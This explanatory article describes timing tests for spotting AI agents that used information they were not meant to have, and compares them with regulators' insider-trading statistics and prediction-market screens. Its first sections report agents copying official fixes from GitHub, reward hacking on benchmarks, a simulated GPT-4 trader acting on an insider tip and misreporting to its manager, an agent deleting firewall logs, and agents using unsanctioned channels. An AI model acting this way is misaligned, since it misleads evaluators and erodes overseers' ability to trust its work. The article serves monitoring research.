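# Detecting from the timing of its actions that an AI agent used information it should not have had

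## The problem and the basic concepts

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that works through a task in steps. It calls software tools to read files, run code, search the web or place orders, and uses the result of each call in its next step. Agents sometimes act on out-of-scope information, which the people who set the task did not intend them to have or use, such as a leaked answer, a restricted file or news of an unannounced merger. Even if there is no record of how the agent got the information, a timing test tries to infer its use by looking for actions that fit a fact before the agent could have learned it by permitted means. Market regulators look for insider trading in a similar way, starting with trades placed shortly before the news.

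Timing evidence comes from the agent log, the time-ordered record of a run. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the final output. The log contains the instructions, tool calls, tool results and any reasoning that the model wrote out. For coding tasks, *Coherence Collapse* (2026) treats a run as a sequence of actions, each paired with the observation that came back. It compares the run with a reference patch, the change that fixed the bug, looking at the files and functions that the patch changes. The simplest timing evidence is the step at which the agent first touched each of these files and functions.

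### Four explanations for one early edit

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report saying that a calendar library shows dates in one time zone a day early. The report doesn't name a file. The agent lists the folders, reads the introductory documentation, and at its fourth step changes line 212 of a file called `offsets.py`, using a command that replaces text without displaying the file. A search first identifies that file as the place where the library computes time zones at step 11. A monitor later compares the run with the maintainers' official fix and finds the same change on the same line.

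This could have happened in four ways: the agent used out-of-scope information, the model remembered the fix from training, the agent worked out the location from what it was allowed to see, or it was lucky.

The agent might have been able to find the official fix in the project's version history or on the web, where agents have found answers in several documented cases. Such a source is out of scope if the task-setter did not want the agent to use it. Similarly, NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating in a 2025 page on AI evaluations if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a written rule or should have known better. This criterion also suits a timing test, which concerns where information came from, not whether the agent is to blame.

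Memorisation is a model's recall of facts from its training data, rather than facts it obtained during the run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents it on a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of a task about a validator that accepted user names ending in a line break, and it reproduced the new validation pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. On another task, the hidden tests require a parameter that the task text does not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which release had introduced it. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how common memorisation is on this benchmark. They revealed each bug report piece by piece to a model that had no access to the code, and human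 experts checked its answers for details it had not yet seen. Every model tested gave clear evidence of prior exposure on more than 65% of tasks, and recalled concrete patch or test content on more than 18%.

An agent can also reach the right answer early by sound inference from permitted facts. In the user-name task, for example, the bug report gives away most of the answer. Grosse's *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* names the module and includes a corrected pattern, so an agent could go straight to the right line having read nothing else. Grosse proposed changing the symbols at both ends of the pattern, while the final fix changed only the last one. An agent that writes exactly the final version is therefore slightly more suspicious than one that copies the report, though a programmer making the smallest possible change would write the same thing. Reports of this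 kind are common. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 patches by an early coding agent and found the complete solution in the issue text in 32.67% of cases. However, judging whether a task text gives away the answer is error-prone. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues had engineers check automated warnings about a coding benchmark. The engineers rejected the warnings on 45 tasks, 26 of which had been flagged as leaking part of the solution or tests in their instructions.

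*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a formal test for inference. It defines the agent's evidence as the set of all environment states that could have produced what the agent has observed. A claim is entailed if it holds in all of those states, refuted if it holds in none, and open otherwise. At step 4 of the calendar run, the claim that the bug is on line 212 is open, because the bug report and a list of folders are compatible with faults in many places. Entailment is a strict standard, though. Good programmers often act on likely guesses, and an agent that has seen thousands of calendar libraries might reasonably expect the fault in a file with that name. Agents can also infer things unrelated to code. OODA Loop's *The agent didn't leak anything. It just figured something out* describes a hypothetical agent that compares a banker's calendar with the legal team's, both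 of which it is allowed to read, and concludes that an unannounced deal is under way. If the agent then acted on that conclusion, its timing would look the same as if the deal had been leaked to it.

The remaining explanation is luck, which is less plausible the more precise the match is and the fewer attempts the agent made. *SWE-sweep* (2026) studied 400 runs by four models on 100 code repositories and found that agents read and edited files involved in a bug far more often than they fixed the bug. A file-level match is therefore weak evidence, while a match on the exact line at the first attempt is much stronger. To measure how much stronger, a monitor needs a baseline, which is the behaviour expected from the same agent without the out-of-scope information.

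### Access, use and need

An accusation that an agent "had the answer" combines three separate questions: whether the agent had access to the information, whether it used that information, and whether it needed it. An agent may open a leaked file and ignore it, or copy a fix that it could have written without help.

Even a complete log leaves some doubt about whether the agent used the information. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, note that observations show what information was available and the sequence of actions shows what the agent did, but neither establishes what the model internally relied on. It is easier to measure whether the agent needed the information, because an evaluator can remove the source and run the task again. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, the code-hosting site,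 on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. In about two thirds of these cases, then, it apparently did not need the copied solution, although some of the 237 may owe something to memorisation, which blocking a website does not affect. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports a similar gap between use and need for another model. It retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs, but its score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0% when the evaluators closed off the sources.

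Someone reading a benchmark score mostly cares whether the agent needed the information, while a security team cares whether the agent accessed it, even if the agent gained nothing by doing so. A timing test bears most directly on whether the agent used the information. If it did, it must have had access, but acting early is weak evidence that it needed the information. The test would also miss an agent that opened a restricted file and carried on as before.

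### Why a monitor would rely on timing

If a complete access record exists, it settles whether the agent had access to the information and is better than any inference from timing. In a well-known 2023 experiment, for example, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated trading firm, gave it an insider tip about a merger, and recorded whether it bought the shares and what it then told its manager. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) disputes that the model itself originated an intent to deceive, partly because the wording of its instructions substantially changed how often it made the trade. In *When Agents Collude* (2026), Onyame, Zhou and colleagues ran seven models through the same scenario and counted insider-informed trades in 35.4% of runs with a single agent and 68.2% of runs with a team of three.

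In this simulation, the transcript contains both the tip and a public recommendation to hold the shares, so the agent certainly had access to the tip, and a purchase goes against the only public advice shown. In one run, Llama-3.1-70B also wrote in its private reasoning that it had based its decision on the insider information. A timing test is unnecessary with this evidence, but if the tip were not in the transcript, the monitor would have only a purchase and a later announcement to examine.

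The tip can be missing for several reasons. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's exact inputs can be difficult to reconstruct because the benchmark, the software wrapped around the model and the model's provider may each supply part of them. Records can also be misleading or deleted. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, describes one scenario in which an attacker works through a trusted agent and the audit logs look legitimate, and another in which a maintenance agent deletes firewall logs because an insider prompts it to. Information can also travel outside the recorded channels. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents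 in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unsanctioned channel during one week in July 2026.

Records of an agent's actions are harder to lose than records of what it read. Even if every record of what it read is gone, an edit remains in the submitted patch and an order remains in the exchange's books. The information the agent may have used usually has a publication date, and a monitor can compare that date with the time of the action without knowing how the agent got the information.

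### Two time scales

The comparison can be between the date of an action and the date a fact became public (calendar time), or between the action's position in a run and the position of the observation that would support it (step order).

Lin and colleagues define step order precisely in SafeActBench, a set of 656 test cases for agents that perform actions such as issuing refunds and updating records. Each action requires certain facts, and it counts as supported only if the agent has established all of them beforehand. Each fact must also concern the right object, so an agent that has looked up the amount of one charge has no support for refunding a different charge, even if the two amounts are equal.

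Both scales apply to the calendar run if the bug was still open when the agent worked on it:

| Moment | Step | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:00 | 1 | The agent reads the bug report |
| 3 March, 10:02 | 4 | The agent edits line 212 |
| 3 March, 10:09 | 11 | A search result first points to that line: availability time |
| 12 March | after the run | The maintainers publish the same fix: reveal time |

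The availability time is the earliest moment the agent could have had the fact by permitted means. The reveal time is when the fact became public, or visible to the monitor. The lead time is how long before the reveal time the agent took an action that fits the fact, here nine days. The run is suspicious because the agent made its edit seven steps before the availability time. A long lead time proves little by itself. If the agent had made the edit at step 15, after the search result, the lead time would still have been nine days, but the run would have looked ordinary.

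The choice of scale also affects which explanations remain. Nobody had published this fix on 3 March, so the model could not have learned it from public training data. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified use bugs that maintainers fixed long ago, so an agent cannot act before publication, the model may have memorised the fix, and step order is the only scale left. But agents often act too early even without a leak. SafeActBench includes 131 cases that require the agent to establish all the evidence and then take exactly one correct action, and none of the ten agent configurations succeeded on more than 61.1% of them. Some of the failures were agents acting before they had the evidence, though the setup contained no leak. An early action that is also exactly right is stronger evidence of a leak, but agents that habitually act early will sometimes be right.

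### How much an early action proves

Monitors have to search for a few real cases among many innocent ones, and the arithmetic of rare events governs how far anyone should trust an alert. The base rate is the share of all cases examined in which the agent really used out-of-scope information. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. With base rate b, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f,

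precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives realistic values from a detector of failed agent runs, which had a sensitivity of 0.632 at a false-positive rate of 10%. Among 1,000 runs with a base rate of 5%, such a detector flags about 32 of the 50 real cases and 95 of the 950 innocent ones, for a precision of 0.25. At a base rate of 1%, precision drops to 0.06. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in detecting agents that an attacker had taken over. At a base rate of 2%, their detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, although it separated hijacked from harmless sessions fairly well by the usual measure. Its precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending only on how many harmless sessions were hard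 to tell from attacks. Neither detector looks for leaked information, but the same formula applies to one that does, and memorised fixes and good guesses are innocent cases that resemble real ones.

For a single run, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the agent used the information than if it did not. Bayes' rule in odds form states that

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

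Say that an agent holding the official fix would make an edit as early as the one in the calendar run 60% of the time, and an agent without it 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 20. With a base rate of 2%, the odds beforehand are 1 to 49, and the calculation is

1/49 × 20 ≈ 0.41, a probability of about 29%.

These percentages are invented, and the 3% is the most worrying because it has to cover memorisation, inference and luck together. Suppose the run came from an old benchmark and the model remembered the patch on 18% of tasks, the lower bound that Chen and colleagues found. If the model edits early half the time when it remembers the patch and 3% of the time when it does not, an agent without access to the fix makes the early edit in about 11% of runs. The likelihood ratio then falls to about 5 and the probability to about 10%. Further evidence multiplies the odds again only if it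 is independent, so five early edits that all come from one remembered patch are worth little more than one.

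## Measuring unusual market movement before an announcement

Market regulators developed baselines for timing evidence long before anyone monitored AI agents. Their standard tool, the event study, compares how a share price moved just before news with how it normally moves. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies it to takeovers and publishes a "market cleanliness statistic", the percentage of takeover announcements that followed an unusual price rise. The FCA has documented the method in enough detail that an outsider can calculate how often it would raise an alert in a market with no leaks.

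### The event study, step by step

A bidder usually pays more for a company than its current market value, so the target's share price jumps when the bid becomes public. If some people know about the bid and buy beforehand, they may push the price up early. Goldman, Hunt and colleagues (2014), in *Why has the FCA's market cleanliness statistic for takeover announcements decreased*, describe how the FCA looked for this early rise until it revised the method in 2024:

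1. Calculate the stock's return for each day, which is the percentage change in its closing price since the day before.
2. Estimate the expected return, meaning the return on a normal day. The FCA took the average daily return over an estimation window of 240 trading days, running from 250 to 11 days before the announcement.
3. Subtract the expected return from the actual return to get each day's abnormal return.
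4. Add up the abnormal returns over the event window, the two trading days before the announcement. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return.
5. Compare this sum with the cumulative abnormal returns from the estimation window. If it is above their 90th percentile, flag the takeover.

A gap separates the two windows so that an early leak does not distort the estimate of normal trading. The method assumes that information rarely leaks more than ten days before the announcement.

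Marlow Pumps, an invented company, announces a takeover on a Thursday before the market opens. Its shares rose by an average of 0.05% a day over the estimation window.

| Day | Closing price | Return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 200p | | | |
| Tuesday | 204p | 2.00% | 0.05% | 1.95% |
| Wednesday | 211p | 3.43% | 0.05% | 3.38% |

The cumulative abnormal return is 1.95% + 3.38% = 5.33%. Suppose the 90th percentile of the stock's two-day cumulative abnormal returns is 3.1%, the 95th is 4.6% and the 99th is 7.9%. The FCA's old test would flag this takeover, and so would a test at the 95th percentile, but a test at the 99th would not. The calculation excludes Thursday morning's jump.

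Other regulators estimate the expected return differently. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) uses the capital asset pricing model, as described in ASIC's *Review of Australian equity market cleanliness* (2016). In this model,

expected return = risk-free rate + β × (market return − risk-free rate),

where β measures how strongly the stock moves with the market. If the whole market had risen 2% on Wednesday and Marlow's β were 1, the model would attribute about two points of that day's rise to the market. In the UK this refinement changes the results very little. Most takeover targets are small companies whose shares trade so rarely that their prices hardly follow the index.

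### What the test would find in a market without leaks

By definition, a tenth of the two-day periods in the estimation window exceed the 90th percentile. If the two days before a takeover are like any other two days, they have a 10% chance of exceeding it. Goldman and colleagues therefore expect a perfectly clean market to score 10% on average rather than zero. In effect, the estimation window serves as a placebo test, in which the analyst runs the same test on periods when a leak was impossible, or in this case unlikely, to see how often it still gives a positive result.

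To remove this floor, let m be the share of takeovers that the test flags, f the share it would flag by chance, and x the share it flags for some other reason. Chance can only add flags among the remaining takeovers, so

m = x + (1 − x)·f, which gives x = (m − f) / (1 − f).

In 2009 the test flagged 30.6% of takeovers, so x was (0.306 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 23%. In 2013 it flagged 15.1%, so x was about 6%. The published figure fell by about half between those years, while x, which excludes what chance explains, fell by about three quarters.

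Applied to the results that Goldman and colleagues report for three thresholds, the same formula gives a rough share of alerts that were probably noise:

| Threshold | Expected by chance | Flagged, 2007–2009 | Share of those flags due to chance | Flagged, 2010–2013 | Share of those flags due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 10% | 29.5% | 27% | 18.5% | 49% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 22.5% | 18% | 12.7% | 36% |
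| 99th percentile | 1% | 9.8% | 9% | 4.4% | 22% |

With the same threshold, a much larger share of the test's flags were due to chance in the later period, because there were fewer price rises that chance does not explain. This is the base-rate effect from the precision formula. Raising the threshold from the 90th to the 99th percentile in 2007–2009 would have removed most of the chance flags, but also more than half of the price rises that chance does not explain.

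News coverage tends to ignore the statistic's 10% floor. The figure for 2018 was 10%, and BusinessLIVE's *Drop in suspicious share price moves before UK takeover announcements* (2019) treated this as a sign that the campaign against market abuse could be working. It might have been, but the statistic stops being informative at 10%. According to the FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse*, the figure for 2021 was 8%, for which the formula gives a negative number of suspicious takeovers.

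A result below the floor is possible because the samples are small. The 2013 sample had 53 takeovers. In a sample that size, a market without leaks would usually score between 2% and 18%, so that year's 15.1% could be chance. Pooling several years is more reliable. The fall from 29.5% of 492 takeovers in 2007–2009 to 18.5% of 341 in 2010–2013 is too large to be chance, and Goldman and colleagues found that it held when they changed the threshold, the event window and the model of expected returns, and when they adjusted for the kinds of company involved. The fall coincided with the regulator's first successful criminal prosecutions for insider dealing, but the researchers could not establish that the prosecutions caused it. They note that insiders may instead have become better at trading without moving the price.

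Australia's method has a much lower floor. ASIC covers all announcements that materially affected the price, good or bad, uses a five-day event window, and flags a movement only if random volatility would produce one that large at most 1% of the time. ASIC's *Review of Australian equity market cleanliness* (2024) gives 6.0% for 2023. That is about six times the 1% floor, whereas the UK's 10% for 2018, though higher, is at the UK's floor.

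Even 1% is probably too low for Australia. ASIC counts an announcement as material if the price moved significantly over a period that starts two trading days before the announcement. A random rise in those two days therefore makes the announcement more likely both to enter the sample and to be flagged by the test. An evaluator would make the same mistake by selecting agent runs with unusually early correct actions and then testing those runs for early correct actions.

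### The 2024 revision

The FCA changed its method in November 2024, and *A revision of our market cleanliness statistic methodology* (Rahimi, Hainsworth and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons. The old test used closing prices up to the day before the announcement, so it missed any leak on the day itself, although 35% of takeover announcements in 2023 came during market hours. It excluded companies that had received another offer within the past year, which removed almost 8% of announcements in 2023. It also counted general market turbulence as movement in a particular stock.

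The new version takes prices every five minutes. The event window covers the 48 hours up to five minutes before the announcement, and the estimation window is now 60 days, from 70 to 11 days before. The biggest change is that the test compares the target with 500 randomly chosen stocks from the FTSE All-Share, a broad index of UK companies. It first ranks each stock's movement in the event window against that stock's own recent history, which gives a percentile. It then ranks the target's percentile against those of the comparison stocks and flags the takeover if this second percentile is above 90.

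Suppose Marlow's rise is at the 96th percentile of the stock's own history. In a calm week, about 20 of the 500 comparison stocks would rank higher against their own histories, so Marlow's second score would also be about 96 and the test would flag it. If the market were rallying, 60 might rank higher, which would lower the second score to 88. The test would then not flag Marlow, even though its price had moved by the same amount.

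Comparing a stock with other stocks can also reveal a suspicious rise that the stock's own history would hide. After a turbulent few months, that history contains so many large movements that the rise no longer stands out. When Rahimi and colleagues ran both tests on daily prices, they found four takeovers in 2020 that ranked only between the 66th and 88th percentiles of their own histories but above the 90th when compared with other stocks. From 2020 to 2023, the comparison added 21 flags that the test against a stock's own history had missed and removed 11 that it had raised. The note calls the 21 "false negatives" and the 11 "false positives", but these are only cases where the two tests disagree, and nobody checked whether anyone had traded on inside information in any of them.

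The new threshold implies the same floor as the old one. If nothing has leaked, the target, like any other stock, has a one in ten chance of landing in the top tenth of the ranking. That chance is approximate, because over 65% of the targets are companies worth less than £200 million, and small, rarely traded stocks may not behave like the rest of the index.

The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26* puts the statistic for 2025 at 41.1%, meaning the test flagged about 41 of every 100 takeovers. If the test flags, by chance, 10% of the takeovers that have no other cause for a flag, then six or seven of those 41 were probably chance and about 35 had some other cause.

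This figure is not comparable with those published before the revision. For 2022, the old method gave 25%, while the new method gives 35.3% according to the FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2023/24*. Most of the additional flags come from looking at the hours before the announcement, not from a looser threshold, since the floor did not rise. When Rahimi and colleagues applied the old test to five-minute prices, it flagged 35 takeovers that it had not flagged with closing prices, 26 of them announced during market hours. The FCA's *Market Cleanliness (MC) statistics* page shows 25% for 2022 and 41.1% for 2025 in the same table, with a warning. A reader who missed the warning would see a 16-point rise, but about ten of those points come from the change of method.

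Figures from the new method can be compared with each other, but only with caution. The FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2024/25* reports a statistic of 30.3% for 2023 and 37.8% for 2024. Rahimi and colleagues had about 65 usable takeovers a year. If the later samples are similar in size, each annual figure has a standard error of around six points, so the rise from 37.8% to 41.1% could easily be chance. The FCA's explanation includes volatile markets, according to Alliance News' *FCA says suspicious share trading occurs before 41% of takeovers* (2026). This is not very convincing for the price statistic, because the comparison with 500 other stocks is meant to remove market-wide volatility.

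### Trading volume

Insiders can also buy without moving the price much, so since 2018 the FCA has measured unusual trading volume as well. According to the FCA's *Abnormal Trading Volume Ratio*, the measure covers all unexpected announcements that could affect a share price, not only takeovers. For each one, the FCA compares the volume traded in the ten working days before the news with the volume in the 20 working days before that, counting in half-days and adjusting for activity in the market as a whole. It uses Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than their variability would explain, at a 5% significance level. It tests shares and derivatives (contracts for betting on the share price without owning the share) separately, and flags the announcement if either test shows an increase.

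In 2025 the FCA found abnormal increases in trading before 154 of 1,898 announcements, or 8.1%. This sample is large enough that the rise from 5.6% in 2024 is unlikely to be sampling error alone. The rate expected by chance is harder to estimate than it is for prices. A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a false increase 2.5% of the time. With two tests per announcement, one for shares and one for derivatives, the combined rate is between 2.5% and about 5%, depending on how closely derivatives trading follows share trading. If the FCA's test is one-sided, these rates double and chance could account for the whole 8.1%. Busy trading also tends to last for several days, but the t-test treats each half-day as independent, which probably raises the false-positive rate further.

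The 8.1% is therefore much weaker evidence of leaks than the 41.1%. The two figures come from different announcements, windows and thresholds, so the gap between them does not show a difference between price leaks and volume leaks.

### Rises that have an innocent cause

About 35% of takeovers in 2025 had a price rise that chance does not explain, but traders can have lawful reasons to buy. The most common is probably press coverage of the bid. City AM's *FCA 'concerned' over number of takeovers leaked to press* reports that the media covered 42 of 110 UK takeovers announced between April 2024 and May 2025 (38%) before any official statement. Someone who buys shares after reading about a bid in the newspaper is acting on public information. The availability time for that trader is when the article was published, not when the company announced the bid.

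The article may itself be based on a leak. The FCA's *Information on Mergers & Acquisitions transactions being leaked to the media* (2025) quotes a bulletin in which the regulator said that people appeared to be deliberately giving deal information to the press. In that case somebody probably broke the rules, but not the readers whose purchases moved the price.

Press coverage could account for nearly all of the excess, since 38% of takeovers had coverage and about 35% had an unexplained rise. It could also account for little of it, because the two groups of takeovers may barely overlap, and an article that appeared three weeks before the announcement would have moved the price before the event window opened. Testing this would require matching the two lists and calculating the statistic separately for takeovers with and without earlier coverage. If the statistic stayed near 40% for takeovers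 without earlier coverage, press reports would not explain the excess.

Analysts can also guess which companies will receive takeover bids. For instance, companies with a low market value relative to the book value of their assets are more likely to receive bids, so an investor who buys their shares may sometimes do so just before an announcement. The timing alone does not distinguish a good guess from a leak, as with the coding agent that finds the right file by sound inference. The bidder may also be buying shares in the target, and ASIC tries to exclude these cases.

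In the UK, a price rise can also cause the announcement. If a company is in takeover talks and its share price moves sharply, the Takeover Panel, which supervises bids, can require it to disclose the talks. According to *FCA finds evidence of unusual trading ahead of 38% of takeover announcements*, by the law firm White & Case, press speculation or share price movements forced 40% of the announcements that opened a UK takeover in 2024. If Marlow's price had risen by chance during talks and the Panel had required an announcement, the FCA's test would have found a suspicious rise just before it. The 10% floor assumes that the announcement date is unrelated to random price movements, so it is too low for forced announcements, although nobody seems to have calculated by how much.

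Goldman and colleagues therefore advise against comparing countries. If companies can wait for a formal offer before making an announcement, insiders have longer to buy and can spread out their purchases, so there is little unusual price movement in the last two days. They cite a study of the Mexican stock exchange in which company announcements had no effect on prices, apparently because all the information had already leaked. Such a market would be rated very clean under the UK test.

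### Leaks that leave no trace in the price

There is reasonable evidence that insider trading moves prices. ASIC cites a 1992 study by Lisa Meulbroek of US enforcement cases, in which the abnormal return on a day with insider trading averaged 3%. On its own, a return of that size would fall just short of the 3.1% threshold for Marlow Pumps. Purchases that are smaller, spread over several weeks or made in derivatives are even harder to detect from the share price.

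ASIC's results suggest that these omissions matter. From November 2018 to April 2024, its price test flagged only 2.27% of announcements about mergers and acquisitions, fewer than for any other type of announcement. But when ASIC examined trading by individual accounts, mergers and acquisitions ranked worst. ASIC suggests that the companies involved tend to be large and heavily traded, and that insiders may know about a deal months ahead, so they can buy without moving the price in the final five days. A low figure from the price test is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked.

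A high figure is evidence about the market as a whole. Boguslawski (2026), in *As suspicious M&A share trading rises, UK watchdog stresses need*, reports that the FCA responded to the latest rise by paying more attention to how firms handle confidential information during a takeover, rather than only pursuing suspected traders. The statistic can support that kind of decision, which requires only evidence that too many prices are rising too early.

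Unusual price movement before an announcement cannot by itself support an accusation, because a share price combines the orders of everyone who traded. Marlow's rise from 200p to 211p could have been caused by one insider, several hundred newspaper readers or a fund that had guessed correctly. To tell these apart, a regulator needs to know who bought, when, and how they normally trade. The FCA and ASIC hold such records and use them in separate measures that score individual accounts.

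## Scoring individual traders for suspicious timing

The FCA's measure of individual trading, the Potentially Anomalous Trading Ratio, covers the period just before news that moved a price significantly. The FCA counts trading in that period as potentially anomalous if it meets three conditions:

1. The trader does not usually deal in that instrument.
2. The trader dealt significantly more in the direction of the news, buying before good news or selling before bad.
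3. The positions opened just before the news made a significant profit.

Suppose three accounts bought shares in Marlow Pumps on the Wednesday before its takeover announcement. One belonged to the finance director's brother, who knew about the bid, and another to a dentist who had read a rumour in the newspaper. Both were buying Marlow shares for the first time. The third belonged to a fund that trades Marlow every week and bought more than usual that day. The brother and the dentist meet all three conditions, while the fund fails the first. The ratio filters out regular traders, including any who are insiders, but it does not distinguish trades based on a leak from trades based on a press report. The second and third conditions also overlap, since almost anyone who buys just before a sharp rise makes a profit.

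The latest ratio is 5.5%, up from 4.1%. The FCA's page labels both figures 2024, but its other new figures are for 2025, so the 5.5% almost certainly is too. The ratio applies only to the 0.5% of trading that took place in a sensitive period, so about 0.03% of all the trading considered was anomalous.

The takeover statistic's definition implies a chance level of 10%, but this ratio's definition doesn't imply one. One could estimate it by reversing the last two conditions and counting traders new to the instrument who bet heavily against the news and lost. People who are only guessing should be wrong about as often as they are right. If the reversed count came to 4%, only about 1.5 percentage points of the 5.5% would need an explanation other than guessing.

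### Five signals in one score

Outsiders cannot check the FCA's account records, but they can study trades on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events. These trades are public on a blockchain, under wallet addresses instead of names. A contract pays $1 if the chosen outcome happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of about 20%.

Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. Their score, published in March 2026, combines five signals:

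- the bet is large compared with other people's bets;
- it is large compared with the trader's own other bets;
- it made a profit;
- the trader placed it shortly before the event;
- the trader bet mostly in one direction.

The screen scores each wallet separately in each market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about the others. It flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs. The flagged bets won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million, or roughly $680 per pair.

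The $143 million could be too high or too low. Mitts and Ofir call it almost certainly a lower bound, because their screen covers only purchases, ignores positions under $500 and misses insiders who keep their bets small. But every innocent bet that the screen flagged inflates the total, and nobody knows which error is larger. The number of flags suggests that many of the flagged bets were innocent. The data cover nearly 50,000 wallets, so the screen flagged more than four pairs per wallet and more than two per market on average. Some of this comes from several markets on the same event, but leaks are probably still not that common.

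### Selecting winners and then counting wins

The 69.9% win rate is weaker evidence than it looks because profit is one of the five signals in the score. Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, made this objection in Business Insider's *'Informed' traders on Polymarket netted $143 million in 'anomalous' profit since 2024* (2026). A winning bet scores higher than an otherwise identical losing bet, so the flagged group will contain too many winners whether or not anyone had inside information.

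When a screen uses profit as a signal, the bets it flags can have a high win rate even if every bettor was guessing. Suppose guessers place 1,000 bets at 50 cents, and about 500 win. If the profit signal leads the screen to flag 35% of the winners and 15% of the losers, it flags about 175 winning bets and 75 losing ones, for a win rate of 70%.

The win rate also depends on the prices paid. A 70% win rate is remarkable for bets bought at 20 cents but ordinary for bets bought at 70 cents. A cleaner design would calculate the score from the four signals that exist before the outcome, and only then compare the win rate with the prices.

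### What a permutation test can establish

Mitts and Ofir report that their win rate is more than 60 standard deviations above chance in a permutation test. This kind of test compares a pattern in the data with the patterns that remain after random reshuffling. It works as follows:

1. Choose a number that measures the pattern.
2. Shuffle the labels that would matter if the suspicion were true, and leave everything else as it was.
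3. Calculate the number again.
4. Repeat many times.
5. Find the share of shuffles that gave a result at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value.

Suppose someone placed ten bets in ten different markets, five of them in the last hour before the event. Four of the late bets won, and one of the early bets did. To test whether the late bets did unusually well, we can shuffle the labels "late" and "early" among the ten bets. There are 252 ways to choose which five are late, and 26 of them put at least four of the five wins in the late group. The p-value is 26/252, or about 10%, so luck could easily explain the pattern.

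Across the same shuffles, the late group has 2.5 wins on average, with a standard deviation of 0.83. The observed four wins are therefore (4 − 2.5) / 0.83 = 1.8 standard deviations above chance.

The result depends on what the shuffle holds fixed. If the late bets cost 90 cents because the outcome was already obvious, they would win more often for that reason alone, so a fair test would shuffle labels only among bets at similar prices. To correct for selecting on profit, the researcher must also recalculate the whole score and reselect the flagged group after every shuffle. Shuffling outcomes among bets the screen has already chosen would leave the selection bias in place.

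Sixty standard deviations is also a less impressive distance than it sounds. The standard deviation of a win rate shrinks as the number of bets grows. For 210,718 independent bets it is about 0.1 percentage points, so 60 standard deviations are about six points. If the shuffled data had a win rate of 64%, say, the formula that removes chance from the takeover statistic would give

(0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.17.

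If informed bettors always win, about one flagged pair in six would then reflect information. Bets on the same event win or lose together, so the real standard deviation, and with it the excess, may be larger. However large the result is in standard deviations, it can't show which pairs are informed. The test rejects only the claim that all the pairs are due to chance, and most of them still could be.

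Mitts says much the same in Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, where he calls the analysis "just a statistical screen". He also counts people who built detailed models of the 2024 US election as informed, because nobody else had their forecasts. The equivalent for an AI agent is sound inference from permitted facts.

The ranking reflects this broad definition. According to Business Insider, most of the 20 most suspicious trades were bets on the 2024 election, whose result nobody could have known in advance. An account called ricosuave666 made about $155,000 from bets on Israeli strikes on Iran, and its gains closely matched those in an Israeli indictment over the use of military secrets. Its most suspicious trade ranked 3,662nd, which is within the top 2% of flagged pairs. The score therefore contains some information, but an investigator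 working down the list would have had to examine thousands of other pairs first.

Ruling out chance may not show where a trader got the information. NPR's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026) describes five well-timed bets by one trader. Mitts put the odds of this happening by chance at virtually zero, but said the trader could have had the information without being an insider.

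### Separating skill from luck

In an April 2026 working paper, Roberto Gomez-Cram and colleagues at London Business School and Yale tried to measure how much of each trader's profit was luck, using 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their test. For each account, the researchers randomly reverse the direction of the bets, so that some purchases become sales, but keep the same events, markets, bet sizes, prices and times. They do this 10,000 times and call the account a "skilled winner" if fewer than 5% of the simulations earn at least as much as it did.

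All bets on one event change direction together. Someone who bet that Trump would win and that Harris would lose made one judgement, so counting the two bets separately would exaggerate the evidence.

The test put 3.14% of accounts, or 54,477, in the skilled group. Another 29% made money without passing and count as lucky winners. Profit alone is a poor guide to skill. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts passed and about 60% of the lucky winners later lost money. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) also found that past profit on Polymarket does not necessarily lead to a lasting advantage.

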